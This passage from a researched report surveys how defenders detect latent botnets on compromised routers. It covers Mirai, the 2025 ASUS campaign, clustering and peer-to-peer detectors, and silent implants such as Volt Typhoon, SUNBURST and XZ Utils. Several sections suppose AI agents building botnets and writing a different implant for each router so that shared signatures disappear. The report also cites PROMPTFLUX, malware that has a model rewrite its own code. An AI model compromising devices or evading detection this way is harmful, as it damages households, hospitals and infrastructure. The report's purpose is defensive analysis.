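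Honeypots and a public malware collection supplied 1,028 samples of Mirai. The team extracted the names of 67 command servers from these samples and used lookup records to find which servers shared infrastructure. The servers fell into 33 separate groups, which suggests that several rival operators were at work. Akamai, a company that protects websites, ran a program that posed as an infected device and collected orders for 15,194 attacks. The team also compared attacking addresses from the victims' records with those that had sent Mirai probes to the telescope. In Akamai's sample from the September attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website, 96% of the addresses matched. For the October attack on Dyn, a company that runs name lookups for large websites, 71% matched, so other devices may have taken part.

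Lookup records may reveal a latent network before it attacks. One name used by the group of servers that attacked Lonestar Cell, a Liberian telephone company, appeared in the records on 1 August. The researchers captured the first sample of the group's malware on 24 October, and the servers launched their first attack two days later. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that careful analysis of lookups could guide preventive measures.

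That is plausible, but less proven than it sounds. The team knew which names to search for because it already had the malware. At least 17% of Mirai's server names had belonged to someone else and expired before the operators registered them, so an early lookup may have been a visit to the previous owner's website. The lookup data starts on 1 August, so the true starting date is unknowable.

The study also shows that having data does not guarantee prompt detection. Merit's telescope recorded Mirai from its first minute, and Mirai was about as conspicuous as a botnet can be, but the earliest public reports came on 31 August. The team's honeypots began collecting in November, and its methods were based on Mirai's source code, which became public on 30 September, after the first large attacks.

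### Thirty requests and 9,000 routers

In the ASUS campaign of 2025, by contrast, intruders gained lasting access to thousands of ASUS routers without installing any malware. GreyNoise (2025), a company that operates decoys around the world, discovered the campaign. The intruders guessed passwords or bypassed the login, exploited a known flaw, and then used the router's own settings to open a remote login service and add their key to it. They also switched off logging. Installing the manufacturer's update later would close the flaw but leave the intruders' key in place. GreyNoise thought the campaign might be preparing a future botnet, which makes it one of the closest known matches for a latent network.

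Over three months, GreyNoise's sensors received just 30 requests connected with the network of compromised routers. Sift, an AI tool that searches the sensors' traffic for anything unusual, flagged three of them on 17 March, and researchers began to investigate the next day. They delayed publication until 28 May while they worked with governments and other companies. By then, scan data from Censys had confirmed that nearly 9,000 routers were compromised.

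GreyNoise saw the decisive requests only on decoys that ran the complete factory software of an ASUS router. Other sensors missed them because they were less convincing. A network telescope never replies, so an attack with several steps would not get past the first. A decoy with only a generic login prompt lacks the ASUS settings page that the intruders needed. Antivirus software would have found no malicious file even if the routers could have run it. The page that the intruders exploited was part of ASUS's built-in security feature (Censys, 2025).

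Still, GreyNoise only narrowly detected the network. Its sensors received one request for every 300 compromised routers, and Sift flagged one request in ten. If the same intruders had stopped at 900 routers, GreyNoise could have expected three requests and 0.3 flags. Assuming that requests arrive independently and in proportion to the network's size, it would have had about a one in four chance of flagging anything. At the same rates, the 50,000 routers of the running example would produce about 167 requests and 17 flags. Decoys like these therefore have a good chance of detecting a large network that is still growing, but will probably miss one that is small or has stopped growing.

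The French company Sekoia announced on 22 May that a group it called ViciousTrap had compromised more than 5,500 devices. SecurityWeek's sources said that this discovery was connected to GreyNoise's.

The intruders' login service used the same unusual port on every router, so Censys could then estimate the scale by searching its old scans for ASUS routers with that port open. It found 6,622 in scans from the beginning of January, about eleven weeks before Sift's alert. The evidence was already in a commercial database, but nobody had a reason to search for that port until a decoy revealed it.

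The count rose to 10,454 on 7 May and dropped to 4,504 by 28 May, with more than 3,200 of that drop in a single day. Censys had removed known decoys from its figures, which explains some of the difference from GreyNoise's 9,000, but the sudden drop probably explains more. A scan can't show why the count dropped. Owners may have cleaned their routers after the news broke, or the operator may have closed the port and kept another way in.

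### The "Zero Botnets" proposal

In both cases, the investigation depended on several organisations that each held part of the evidence. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, in a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, propose making such cooperation permanent. They adopt the Council on Foreign Relations slogan "Zero Botnets" as a goal rather than a forecast, and argue for focusing on reducing the time until detection. Security software on devices often recognises a new botnet only months after its operator began preparing it. Observatories on the main routes of the internet could detect the preparations if they pooled their records.

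The method starts with a very large table with a row for every sender, a column for every receiver, and a packet count in each cell. The observatories replace the real addresses with meaningless labels. Many patterns survive because relabeling doesn't change which senders contact the same receivers. Software then learns what normal traffic looks like and reports departures from it. In one example, different sets of about 75 senders contacted about ten receivers in regular bursts, a pattern the paper describes as characteristic of command servers. Kepner and colleagues estimate that a thousand servers could process ten times North America's non-video traffic.

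Pooling data across providers would help most against small networks. *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* (Constantin, 2026) describes JDY, a network linked to Volt Typhoon that had doubled in size by June. If 1,500 routers were spread evenly over 40 providers, each would have about 38, few enough to overlook. A shared observatory could let the providers see all 1,500 together.

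A system that can see who contacts the same server can also see who contacts the same clinic, lawyer or political party. Kepner and colleagues acknowledge concerns about privacy and warrantless surveillance, but say that their technical analysis doesn't address them directly. Their partial answer is to run the analysis on anonymised records without the content of messages, and to have investigators restore the real addresses only of senders that are probably part of a botnet. Researchers would sign agreements not to reverse the anonymisation. The observatories would act with their users' consent and need not cover all traffic, and a company or non-profit could run them without a central role for government.

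This answers only part of the objection. The paper suggests that restoring only suspects' addresses could cut the amount of identified data a billionfold, but that figure comes from comparing packets per year with infected devices, which are different things. The system would still take in traffic from just as many households. Somebody has to collect the real addresses before replacing them, and a distinctive pattern of connections can identify a person whose address is hidden. Consent is also a problem, because every connection has two ends and a provider can ask only its own customer. The design leaves government out, but this is a weak safeguard, because the same paper later calls the defence of cyberspace against hostile states a government responsibility.

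*Holoscope* (2025) describes a more modest kind of sharing, in which each participating organisation contributes a sensor that collects only unsolicited traffic. This avoids most of the privacy problem, since ordinary customers don't send messages to telescopes and decoys, but it also misses the outgoing check-ins that could reveal an idle network. The records that would make the Belfer proposal useful in the latent phase also create most of its privacy problem.

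### A choice for a limited budget

An internet provider that can afford three vantage points should probably start with its own flow records. The provider already handles the traffic, and flow records are the only ones in the table that cover every customer's router and may keep accumulating evidence after the network stops growing. The main expense is storing them long enough. With one packet in 1,000 sampled, a week of records would include only about 85 of the 1,250 compromised routers, compared with about 320 for a month.

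A network operator's second purchase should be a set of decoys that run the real software of the router models its customers own. Flow records contain thousands of unexplained patterns, and a decoy can supply a detail, such as a server address or an unusual port, that makes one of them suspicious. Decoys needn't be expensive. Kempen and colleagues paid about $79 a day for 336 rented machines, although these only listened for traffic, and imitating a router convincingly takes more skilled work.

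Internet-wide scan data ranks third, mostly because of its archive. Once a decoy has revealed what to look for, old scans can show how far the intrusion has spread and roughly when it began. A provider that runs its own lookup service might reasonably prefer to keep that service's logs instead of scan data, especially if its flow records are sparse. Running its own network telescope would be a poor use of money, because agents can choose their targets from a list and other organisations already publish what their telescopes find.

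A university or a small national agency usually has no customer traffic to examine. If it can afford two vantage points, it should choose decoys and scan data, the combination that worked in the ASUS case. Once it has something specific to look for, it should ask a provider or a backbone company to search their own flow records.

Neither choice covers every network. If agents only keep a list of stolen passwords, without opening a new service on the routers or having them contact anyone, the flow records and scans will contain no sign of the network. The decoys might still record the break-ins, but only while the agents are looking for more routers.

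## Grouping machines that behave alike

In the running example, a month of one provider's sampled flow records contains about 320 of its 1,250 compromised routers, among hundreds of thousands of clean ones. Each of the 320 may look normal on its own, because most appear only once, in a single short connection, but they may still resemble one another. Households use the internet in different ways, while devices running the same implant tend to contact the same places, send messages of the same length and keep to the same schedule.

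### BotMiner

*BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) presents a detection system based on the assumption that bots in the same botnet communicate in similar ways and carry out similar harmful activity. The system clusters the computers on a network twice, once by their communication and once by their harmful activity, and reports computers that are grouped together both times.

To cluster by communication, BotMiner takes one day of connections from inside the network to the outside. It combines all of a computer's connections to the same address and port into one record, then measures connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. For each measure it counts how many values fall into each of 13 ranges, so every record becomes a list of 52 numbers. A clustering algorithm groups similar records roughly at first, using only the mean and variance of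 each measure, and then more finely, using all 52 numbers. Because these numbers don't include the destination, two bots that report to different servers can end up in the same cluster if their connections are similar on the four measures.

To cluster computers by activity, BotMiner logs which ones scan other machines, send spam, try to exploit flaws or download programs. It then groups those that do the same thing in a similar way, such as scanning the same port or downloading files that begin identically.

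The last step measures overlap. For each computer that did something suspicious, BotMiner compares every activity cluster A that contains it with every communication cluster C that contains it, and adds up the values of

|A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

which is the number of computers in both clusters divided by the number in at least one. Suppose eight computers scan the same port, ten communicate alike, and six do both. The two clusters contain 12 different computers, so each of the six gains 6/12 = 0.5. Overlaps between different kinds of harmful activity also add to the score. In the prototype any score above zero made a computer a suspect, and a further round of clustering sorted the suspects into separate botnets.

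Gu and colleagues tested BotMiner on ten days of traffic from a Georgia Tech campus network in late 2007, with about 640 to 880 active computers a day. They took recordings of eight botnets, with 374 bots in total, and mixed each into one day of the campus traffic. BotMiner found all eight botnets and 372 of the 374 bots. On the campus traffic alone, it raised 37 false alarms in ten days, an average of about 0.5% of active computers a day. Many of these computers had only downloaded a program from a website that was not on the team's list of popular sites. At a provider with 500,000 routers, the same rate would produce more than 2,000 false alarms a day.

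The detection rate is less solid than it looks, because the evidence of harmful activity for 354 of the 374 bots came from outside the recordings. The recording of the largest botnet, with 259 bots, contained only command traffic, so the team assumed that its monitors would have noticed the scanning. In the recording of Storm, a botnet known for spam, the people running the 13 bots had disabled spam for legal reasons. The team ran an unrestricted copy separately and saw it send plenty of spam. A separate run also showed that Nugache, which had 82 bots in the test, scanned other machines. Using this outside evidence was reasonable, because all three botnets were scanning or sending spam.

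An idle latent network does neither, so the activity half of the method would find nothing. BotMiner scores only computers with suspicious activity, so the 1,250 idle routers would receive no score. The communication half can't replace the activity half, because it produced between 1,673 and 4,958 clusters a day from fewer than 900 computers on the campus, and almost all of those clusters were presumably harmless. A latent network might still show one kind of activity, program downloads, when its routers fetch a new version of their implant. But downloads were also a major cause of the false alarms.

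### Regular call-backs

A call-back test covers one device and one destination at a time. It measures whether the gaps between successive connections are more regular than a person would produce.

Two botnets in Gu and colleagues' collection show how an operator can weaken this test. In one, each bot contacted its server about every five minutes. In the other, each bot waited a random time between zero and ten minutes. The gaps average five minutes in both botnets, but their standard deviation is close to zero in the first and 2.9 minutes in the second, so a test for equal gaps would catch only the first. Over longer periods, though, the second is still oddly steady, with each bot making about 12 connections an hour, usually give or take two, day and night. BotMiner, which counts connections per hour instead of timing the gaps, grouped all the bots correctly in both cases.

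Regular contact with a server is weak evidence that a device is compromised, because uncompromised devices also check the time, look for new email and ask for updates on a schedule. An investigator needs some other reason to suspect the server.

Slow check-ins are a bigger problem. If the 1,250 routers check in once a day, about 45 of them will appear at least twice in a month of sampled records. Only about four will appear three times, the minimum needed to compare two gaps between check-ins. Call-back tests therefore suit implants that check in often, like those at the dental clinic, which asked for instructions every five seconds.

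When sampling traffic, a provider could favour packets that are likely to come from bots. Zhang's *Effective and scalable botnet detection in network traffic* (2012) describes a system that does this and passes the traffic of a small share of computers to slower, more thorough detectors. This only helps if the sampler also favours packets from a router that makes one short connection a day.

### Fifty routers of one model

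Counting how many devices contact a destination works better when devices check in infrequently, because each device has to appear only once. Gu and colleagues describe an earlier system, Reiter and Yen's TAMD, that groups traffic by outside destination, similar content and similar operating systems. It focuses on destinations that are busier than before.

Suppose about 20 of the 20 million routers contact a certain address in a normal week. This week 50 do, and all 50 are the same model.

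If routers contacted the address independently, the weekly count would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare independent events. With an average of 20, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and the probability of 50 or more is about one in 80 million. But if the provider has to check 100 million addresses with similar averages, at least one will probably reach 50 by chance in any given week, so a count that high is not conclusive on its own.

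Real counts also vary more than this model allows, because an advertisement or a popular game can send many households to the same address at once. If past weekly counts for this address have a standard deviation of 15, a count of 50 or more would occur about once in 20 weeks, assuming a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for such counts. The provider therefore needs months of history for the address to tell how unusual the week was.

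The shared model is much stronger evidence. If 2% of all routers are of that model, a random group of 50 would include about one. The probability that all 50 would be of that model is about 1 in 10⁸⁵, which is too small for chance to explain the match, however many addresses are examined. The 50 routers must have something in common, though not necessarily an intruder.

A firmware update is the obvious innocent explanation. Manufacturers often test an update on a few devices first, so these 50 could be the start of a release to all 400,000 routers of the model. In that case, each router should download several megabytes, the number of routers should soon rise into the thousands, and the address should belong to the manufacturer or a company it hires. A check-in would more likely consist of a few packets, repeated day after day by mostly the same routers.

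The most direct test is to buy the same model, install the latest firmware and see whether it contacts the address. If it does, the 50 routers have probably not been broken into, although a new device may also do this because of a backdoor installed at the factory, as with the Android boxes. If the new router doesn't contact the address, investigators can search scan data for another trait the 50 share, such as the unusual open port in the ASUS case.

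If these 50 routers were spread over 40 providers, each provider would see only one or two, so the providers would have to pool their counts to notice the rise.

An operator would also struggle to keep the number of routers per server this low. At 50 routers per server, a network of 50,000 needs 1,000 servers, all rented or stolen. If all 50,000 routers check in daily with one server, about 3,400 will appear in a week of sampled records. For a centrally controlled network of that size, shared destinations are probably the best clue in the traffic.

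### Quiet peer-to-peer botnets

In a peer-to-peer network there may be no such destination. *Detecting Stealthy P2P Botnets Using Statistical Traffic Fingerprints* (Zhang, Perdisci and colleagues, 2011) describes a system for this case that detects botnets whose attacks nobody can see. It first picks out computers that seem to use any peer-to-peer program, including legitimate ones such as Skype. It then derives a statistical fingerprint for each type of peer-to-peer traffic and uses these fingerprints to separate botnets from legitimate programs, even if both run on the same computer.

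Peer-to-peer programs can be fingerprinted because they spend much of their time on maintenance, such as checking which peers are still online. The size of these messages depends on the program, whatever the user is doing, and encryption usually doesn't hide it. *CoCoSpot* (Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann, 2013) compared sequences of message lengths to identify command channels in general, not just peer-to-peer ones. It recognised more than 88% of command connections from over 20 botnets, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. It relied on labelled examples, so it is most useful after a decoy has captured an implant.

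Zhuang and Chang (2018), in *Enhanced PeerHunter*, added the idea that bots in the same botnet contact many of the same peers. Their system looks for traffic that goes to at least 30 different networks in a day, a sign of peer-to-peer software. It then compares pairs of computers whose traffic has the same protocol and average packet sizes, dividing the number of addresses both contacted by the number either contacted. This ratio averaged between 3.5% and 7.9% for four file-sharing programs and ranged from 30% to 100% for five botnets. The system links computers with a ratio above 10%, sorts them into communities, and reports those whose links are dense and strong.

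It found all 37 bots among 10,000 computers without a false alarm. These botnets were quiet in that they were not attacking anyone, but even the one with the fewest connections, Kelihos, made about 15,000 per bot per day.

A router in the peer-to-peer version of the running example contacts 20 others a day, so it can't reach 30 networks and the first step would discard it. Lowering the requirement to ten networks would let most such routers through, along with 44 of the 9,236 ordinary computers in Zhuang and Chang's test data. The second step would still fail to group them. Two lists of 20 routers, picked at random from 50,000, share an address in only about one pair out of 125. Such a pair normally shares one address out of 39, or 2.6%, below the required 10%.

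Random lists are close to the worst case for defenders. In practice, routers restart, change addresses and drop out, so many may come to rely on the same few that stay online, which would make their lists overlap more. An operator who wants a reliable network has some reason to let this happen.

Another method, BotGrep, doesn't need shared contacts in this sense. Zhuang and Chang explain that it looks for groups that a random walk quickly spreads across. A walk that starts at one compromised router and moves to a random contact at each step has 160,000 possible routes after four steps, enough to reach most of the 50,000 routers. A walk among ordinary customers wouldn't spread this way, because they mostly contact websites and rarely each other.

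BotGrep would need the providers to pool their records, since 39 out of 40 contacts lead to another provider's customer. Sampling would miss many of the connections, but if the lists stay the same and each contact takes about ten packets, a month of records would still contain about five of each router's 20 contacts. That should be enough to keep most of the group connected. Zhuang and Chang object that BotGrep finds a structured group but doesn't establish that it is a botnet. A file-sharing or gaming network might look much the same, so somebody would still have to examine a few of the routers.

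### Good scores on artificial networks

Most of these results come from tests that the researchers assembled themselves, and a system's score can drop sharply on someone else's test. Zhuang and Chang tried a detector by Zhang and co-workers whose description matches *Building a Scalable System for Stealthy P2P-Botnet Detection* (2014), the follow-up to the fingerprint paper. At one setting, it found all the bots in the Waledac botnet. When the same bots shared their computers with file-sharing programs, which is the situation the fingerprints were supposed to handle, it found none at that setting and 60% at another. Zhuang and Chang were promoting a rival system, so their comparison is not neutral either. They add that the earlier test data had contained twice as many bots as legitimate peer-to-peer users, which made the bots easier to group.

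Machine-learning detectors, which learn from examples to tell bots from ordinary computers, are particularly exposed to this problem. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argue that machine learning is good at recognising activity similar to its training examples, but intrusion detectors are supposed to find new kinds of attack. Traffic also varies so much between networks that normal behaviour is hard to define. Zhuang and Chang report that detectors trained on labelled botnets in earlier research scored very highly but tend to miss botnets that were not in the training data. Another earlier detector, trained only on normal behaviour, detected 91.3% of bots but raised many false alarms.

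Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Every paper made at least three. In 60% the data did not adequately represent the real problem, and in 57% the detector had benefited from information it would not have in practice, such as future data or test data. A detector may also learn to recognize a range of addresses rather than the attacks, if most attacks in the data come from that range. The team published a shorter version, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, in 2024.

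*Enhanced PeerHunter* doesn't learn from labelled examples, but several of these criticisms still apply to it. Its perfect score is an average over 100 test networks, but all of them contain the same 37 bots and the same 60 file-sharing computers. Only the ordinary computers around them vary. Zhuang and Chang also chose the final thresholds after seeing the results on those same networks. When they required an average overlap of at least 15% within a community, there were no false alarms, but at 10% there were up to 29. At 60%, the system missed every Storm bot.

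They could not be sure which computers were clean, either. With a looser filter they got 47 false alarms, and four of the addresses were on a list of known spammers. They concluded that the system had discovered real infections. This may be true, but the background traffic had been anonymised, and if that included the addresses, the four on the spam list belonged to other computers.

A provider that wants to buy such a detector should ask for a harder test. The supplier should fix all the settings using one provider's older traffic, then run the detector on another provider's newer traffic, including a botnet that wasn't used to develop the detector. The supplier should also report the number of false alarms per day, since even a small percentage can mean thousands of them.

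*Countering Botnets* (2011), Georgia Tech Research Corporation's final report on the programme that also funded BotMiner, says that the security company Damballa built several of the programme's algorithms into products for major internet providers and other large customers. The algorithms it names monitor and redirect name lookups, and it doesn't mention BotMiner's clustering among them.

### If every foothold were different

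All these methods depend on an operator repeating something. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, point out that ordinary botnets follow the same steps on every machine, so one patch or shared signature can stop them everywhere. They expect that agents that adapt at each step will break this pattern and make signatures harder to establish and shorter-lived.

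*PeerHunter* (2017), the predecessor of Zhuang and Chang's system, already notes that bots can randomise their communication without losing any important function. Gu and colleagues had hoped that randomness might reveal bots, because machines that follow the same random pattern still have that pattern in common. The botnet with waits of zero to ten minutes supports this idea. But agents could give each router its own program and schedule, leaving no common pattern of this sort to find.

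Suppose agents did this for all 50,000 routers. Some shared features would disappear and others would not.

| Shared feature | With different code and timing on every router |
|---|---|
| Message lengths and packet sizes | Mostly disappear |
| Regular intervals | Disappear as a group feature; a single router may still be regular |
| A common server | Remains, unless the operator also uses many servers |
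| Routers that contact one another | Remains in a peer-to-peer network |
| Router model and way in | Remains if agents reuse one method for each model |
| A move to a new server | Remains if the routers move at about the same time |

The last feature, moving to a new server together, deserves more attention than it gets. When the dental clinic's botnet changed servers, all eight machines switched from one address to another within an afternoon. A provider could look for such moves without knowing anything about the implants. Two unrelated groups of 50 routers, picked at random from 20 million, have only about one chance in 8,000 of sharing any member. If 30 of the 50 routers that abandon one address turn up at the same new one a week later, chance is not a plausible explanation. A legitimate company that moves its service to another host would produce the same pattern, so investigators would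 again have to find out who owns both addresses.

Gu and colleagues argue that in the extreme case, where an operator gives every machine its own communication and its own tasks, the machines no longer act together and so aren't a botnet by the paper's definition. That follows from the definition, but it wouldn't help a hospital, because the routers could behave differently for a year and still flood the same website on the same morning.

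Giving each machine a different implant would probably be affordable. If an agent needed six minutes on a rented graphics processor to write each one, all 50,000 would cost $5,000 to $10,000 at the rental prices Air and colleagues give. Keeping the implants working would be harder. The clinic's agent needed a person's help to move just eight machines. With 50,000 different programs, many would crash or fail to reconnect, and a household whose internet keeps dropping out may reset the router or call the provider.

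Agents are therefore more likely to write one implant for each router model and vary it slightly, at least until they become more reliable. With 50 models, there would be about 1,000 similar routers per model across all providers, but only 25 per model at each provider. Groups of 1,000 are large enough for the methods in this section, provided the routers check in often enough to appear in the records.

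## Searching for implants that stay silent

Some footholds send nothing until the operator contacts them, so defenders have no similar connections to group. They have to look for these footholds on the devices themselves, in old login records, and in the software that suppliers distribute.

### Four kinds of silent foothold

A packet-triggered implant reads the traffic that reaches a device and ignores everything except a packet with a particular pattern, which only its operator is supposed to know. When that packet arrives, the implant opens a connection for the operator. It doesn't need to keep a port open while it waits, so an internet-wide scan gets the same responses it would get from a clean device.

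Other intruders alter the firmware, the device's built-in software. The change survives a restart and often a factory reset, because on many devices a reset erases only the owner's settings.

An intruder with a stolen password may not need an implant. They can log in as an employee and use the administration tools already on the system, which security specialists call living off the land. There is no malicious file to find, and the real employee may run the same commands every week.

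An intruder can also change a program before its maker distributes it. Customers then install the backdoor themselves as part of a normal update.

### Volt Typhoon's stolen passwords

Volt Typhoon, the Chinese state-linked group with the network of old routers, is the best-known user of stolen credentials. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a February 2024 advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, describes the group's break-ins at communications, energy, transport and water organisations. The group had kept its access to some of these organisations for at least five years.

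They typically got in through a flaw in a router, firewall or remote-access device, stole an administrator's password and then connected as that person. After that they did very little. In one network they probably copied the database that holds accounts and their scrambled passwords from three central servers over four years, which kept their stolen passwords up to date. They deleted selected log entries and may sometimes have avoided logging in outside working hours. CISA concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical systems in a crisis. China denies any involvement.

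Microsoft first noticed traces of the group in 2021 while investigating an attack on a port in Houston, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. uncovers hacking campaign targeting Guam's critical infrastructure*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The Record's *Chinese hackers behind Guam breach have been spying on US military* reports that the security company Secureworks had also been handling incidents by the group since mid-2021. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) accordingly dates the campaign from mid-2021. But five years before CISA's advisory is early 2019, so the usual starting date probably reflects when defenders began to notice the group.

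One victim was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* reports that the FBI phoned its assistant general manager in November 2023. The intruders had been inside since February and had taken data on operating procedures and the layout of the grid. The utility was already installing monitoring tools from the security company Dragos, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, so it might eventually have found the intrusion without the call.

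Nobody knows how many victims there are. US officials told reporters in 2024 that any figure was "likely an underestimate", and news reports from October 2026 support that view. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon got into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through a chain of rapidly changing compromised devices, known as Silent Train. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that began after the authorities, with court approval, cleaned up routers the group had used earlier. It cites sources who say the operation also affected Energy Department facilities. *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026) points out that officials had long called these intrusions highly sophisticated but had released few details to support this. Without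 those details, other organisations had little to search for.

### SUNBURST and XZ Utils

Intruders whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence hid a backdoor called SUNBURST in updates to Orion, a program for monitoring large computer networks made by the American company SolarWinds. SolarWinds distributed the first of these updates in March 2020, and the backdoor stayed hidden until December. Up to 18,000 customers installed it. The intruders went further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies, and left the backdoor unused at the rest.

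SUNBURST stayed silent for up to two weeks after installation, then looked up a server name that encoded the victim's identity. Many organisations had these lookups in their logs, but nobody knew which name to search for.

The security company FireEye discovered the backdoor while investigating a break-in at its own network. Its security team had noticed that one employee's account had a second phone registered for login codes, and the employee didn't recognise the phone. FireEye traced the intrusion to its Orion server, took the Orion software apart and found SUNBURST. Half a year earlier, the US Justice Department had noticed odd traffic from one of its own Orion servers, *Wired* reported in 2023. The department called in outside investigators and consulted SolarWinds, but neither found the backdoor.

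The backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression tool that most Linux systems include, lasted only about five weeks. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had worked on the tool for more than two years and earned the right to publish new versions, then in February 2024 released one containing the backdoor. It let whoever held a particular secret key run commands through a server's remote login service, which behaved normally for everyone else.

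The backdoor also slowed logins by about half a second. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed the delay in March 2024 while measuring a database's performance. He investigated and published his findings on 29 March. By then, the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, including Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

### BRICKSTORM and J-magic

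BRICKSTORM is a backdoor that suspected Chinese state hackers install on equipment that can't run ordinary security software, such as network appliances and the servers that manage a company's virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical hardware). *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology companies. The intruders had gone undetected for 393 days on average.

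CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes one organisation where intruders used BRICKSTORM from April 2024 until at least 3 September 2025, about 17 months. CISA could not establish how they first got in. The security company NVISO found that hackers had been using BRICKSTORM against European industries since at least 2022. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company Volexity discovered another version on a storage system while responding to an incident in September 2025.

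Most copies of BRICKSTORM contact a command server. This traffic should stand out, since an appliance rarely needs to contact anyone except its manufacturer, but few companies check for it. After one victim began investigating, the intruders installed a copy with a timer that kept it silent until a date months later. A team that removed the implants it knew about and then watched the traffic for a few weeks would have concluded that the network was clean.

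Yoder and colleagues never saw the same sample or server name at two victims, so a list of known files helped little. They had most success with YARA rules, which describe fragments of code that different versions of a program share. Several customers found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their backups. In some cases the intruders had already deleted it from the live system, and copies remained only in the backups.

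J-magic, a packet-triggered implant, ran on Juniper routers used by businesses. When the right packet arrived, the implant sent back a cryptographic challenge before giving access, presumably to keep other hackers out. Researchers at Lumen described it in January 2025, after studying a sample uploaded to a public malware-checking service in September 2023. They linked it to about three dozen networks and dated the campaign from mid-2023 to at least mid-2024. BPFDoor, a similar implant for Linux servers, had been in use for around five years when researchers described it publicly in 2022.

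### Planned search, side effect, tip or luck

| How the discovery came about | Cases |
|---|---|
| Planned search | BRICKSTORM in customers' backups; J-magic in a malware collection |
| Side effect of another investigation | Microsoft's first traces of Volt Typhoon; SUNBURST at FireEye |
| Outside tip | Volt Typhoon at the Littleton utility |
| Luck | XZ Utils |

Some of these labels depend on the point of view. The call to Littleton was a tip for the utility, but the FBI must have learned of the intrusion somehow, perhaps through a planned search. FireEye found the backdoor in Orion without looking for it, but this was not only luck, because its employees followed up on an unfamiliar phone.

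The table shows that a planned search can succeed once the searchers know what to look for. Companies found BRICKSTORM in their backups because Mandiant had already studied it elsewhere, but whoever discovered the first copy didn't have that help.

The table can't show how well planned searches work in general, because it leaves out the ones that failed. If two planned searches for silent implants succeeded last year, the table would look the same whether defenders had carried out ten or 1,000, though searching would be a good method in the first case and a poor one in the second. The table also leaves out implants that nobody has found, which probably differ from the ones in it. FireEye's intruders registered a phone, and the XZ backdoor slowed down logins, but a well-written implant that its operator has never used gives defenders neither kind of clue.

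The XZ case is also worrying because there is little sign that routine checks were about to find the backdoor when Freund noticed it. However, they had had only five weeks to find it, and the move to stable versions would have brought more users and more scrutiny.

### Dwell times of discovered intrusions

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) measures dwell time, the time between an intrusion and its discovery. In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs at the victim company. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers announced themselves in the remaining 14%. The median was nine days when victims discovered the intrusion themselves and 25 when outsiders told them.

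Attackers usually announce themselves because they want a ransom. The operator of a latent network has no reason to, so the espionage figure is the better guide. Even that figure is probably too low, because it includes only discovered intrusions.

Suppose intruders plant 100 footholds on the same day. Defenders find 60 of them after ten days and 30 after 120 days, while ten are still hidden after 1,000 days. The average dwell time of the 90 discovered footholds is 47 days. The average for all 100 is already 142 days and still rising. The median is ten days in both cases, so it does not reflect the ten that remain hidden.

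If a better search then finds those ten on day 1,000, the published average triples from 47 to 142 days, even though defenders have improved. A similar effect may have contributed to the rise from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to the number of espionage and North Korean cases it handled. More such cases could mean more intrusions or better detection of old ones.

The figures are even less informative about agent-built networks. If agents planted footholds in March 2026, none can have a dwell time of more than nine months yet, so any longer dwell times will appear in the statistics only later. Mandiant also counts only organisations that hire it, so its figures leave out households with compromised routers.

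### Six steps of a search

A search starts with an inventory, because nobody checks a device they have forgotten. Yoder and colleagues recommend listing the equipment that every organisation has, such as firewalls and file storage, and then asking each team about its specialised devices. A scan of the internal network can then find addresses that respond but don't appear in the security software's reports. These may belong to machines that somebody meant to retire or to a demonstration unit from a sales pitch. Building the inventory mainly takes staff time. The scan misses devices that are switched off, and an internet provider may have no list of the routers its customers bought themselves.

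The next step is to compare each device's firmware and settings with a known good copy. Defenders usually compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if even one bit of the file does, and check it against the manufacturer's. This requires no knowledge of the implant, so it would still work if agents wrote a different one for every router, whereas YARA rules might not. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite PROMPTFLUX, malware Google documented in 2025 that contained instructions for a Gemini model to rewrite the malware's entire code every hour.

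A compromised router may present a clean copy of its firmware when asked, so the most reliable check is to open the router and read its storage directly. This is expensive. In the running example, one router in 400 is compromised, and a provider would have to pick about 1,200 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one. At two hours each, that is 2,400 hours of work, more than a year for one technician, and the customers would need replacements in the meantime. (What to conclude if all 1,200 look clean is a separate question.)

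Settings are easier to check remotely, and in the ASUS campaign they contained the intruders' login key. But households legitimately choose different settings, so there is no single good copy to compare them with.

Comparison with the manufacturer's copy also fails when that copy is compromised, as with the Android boxes. SUNBURST had a valid digital signature from SolarWinds. The XZ backdoor was a partial exception because one piece of it was in the release package but not in the public source code. Comparing the two would have shown the difference, although release packages normally contain harmless extra files too.

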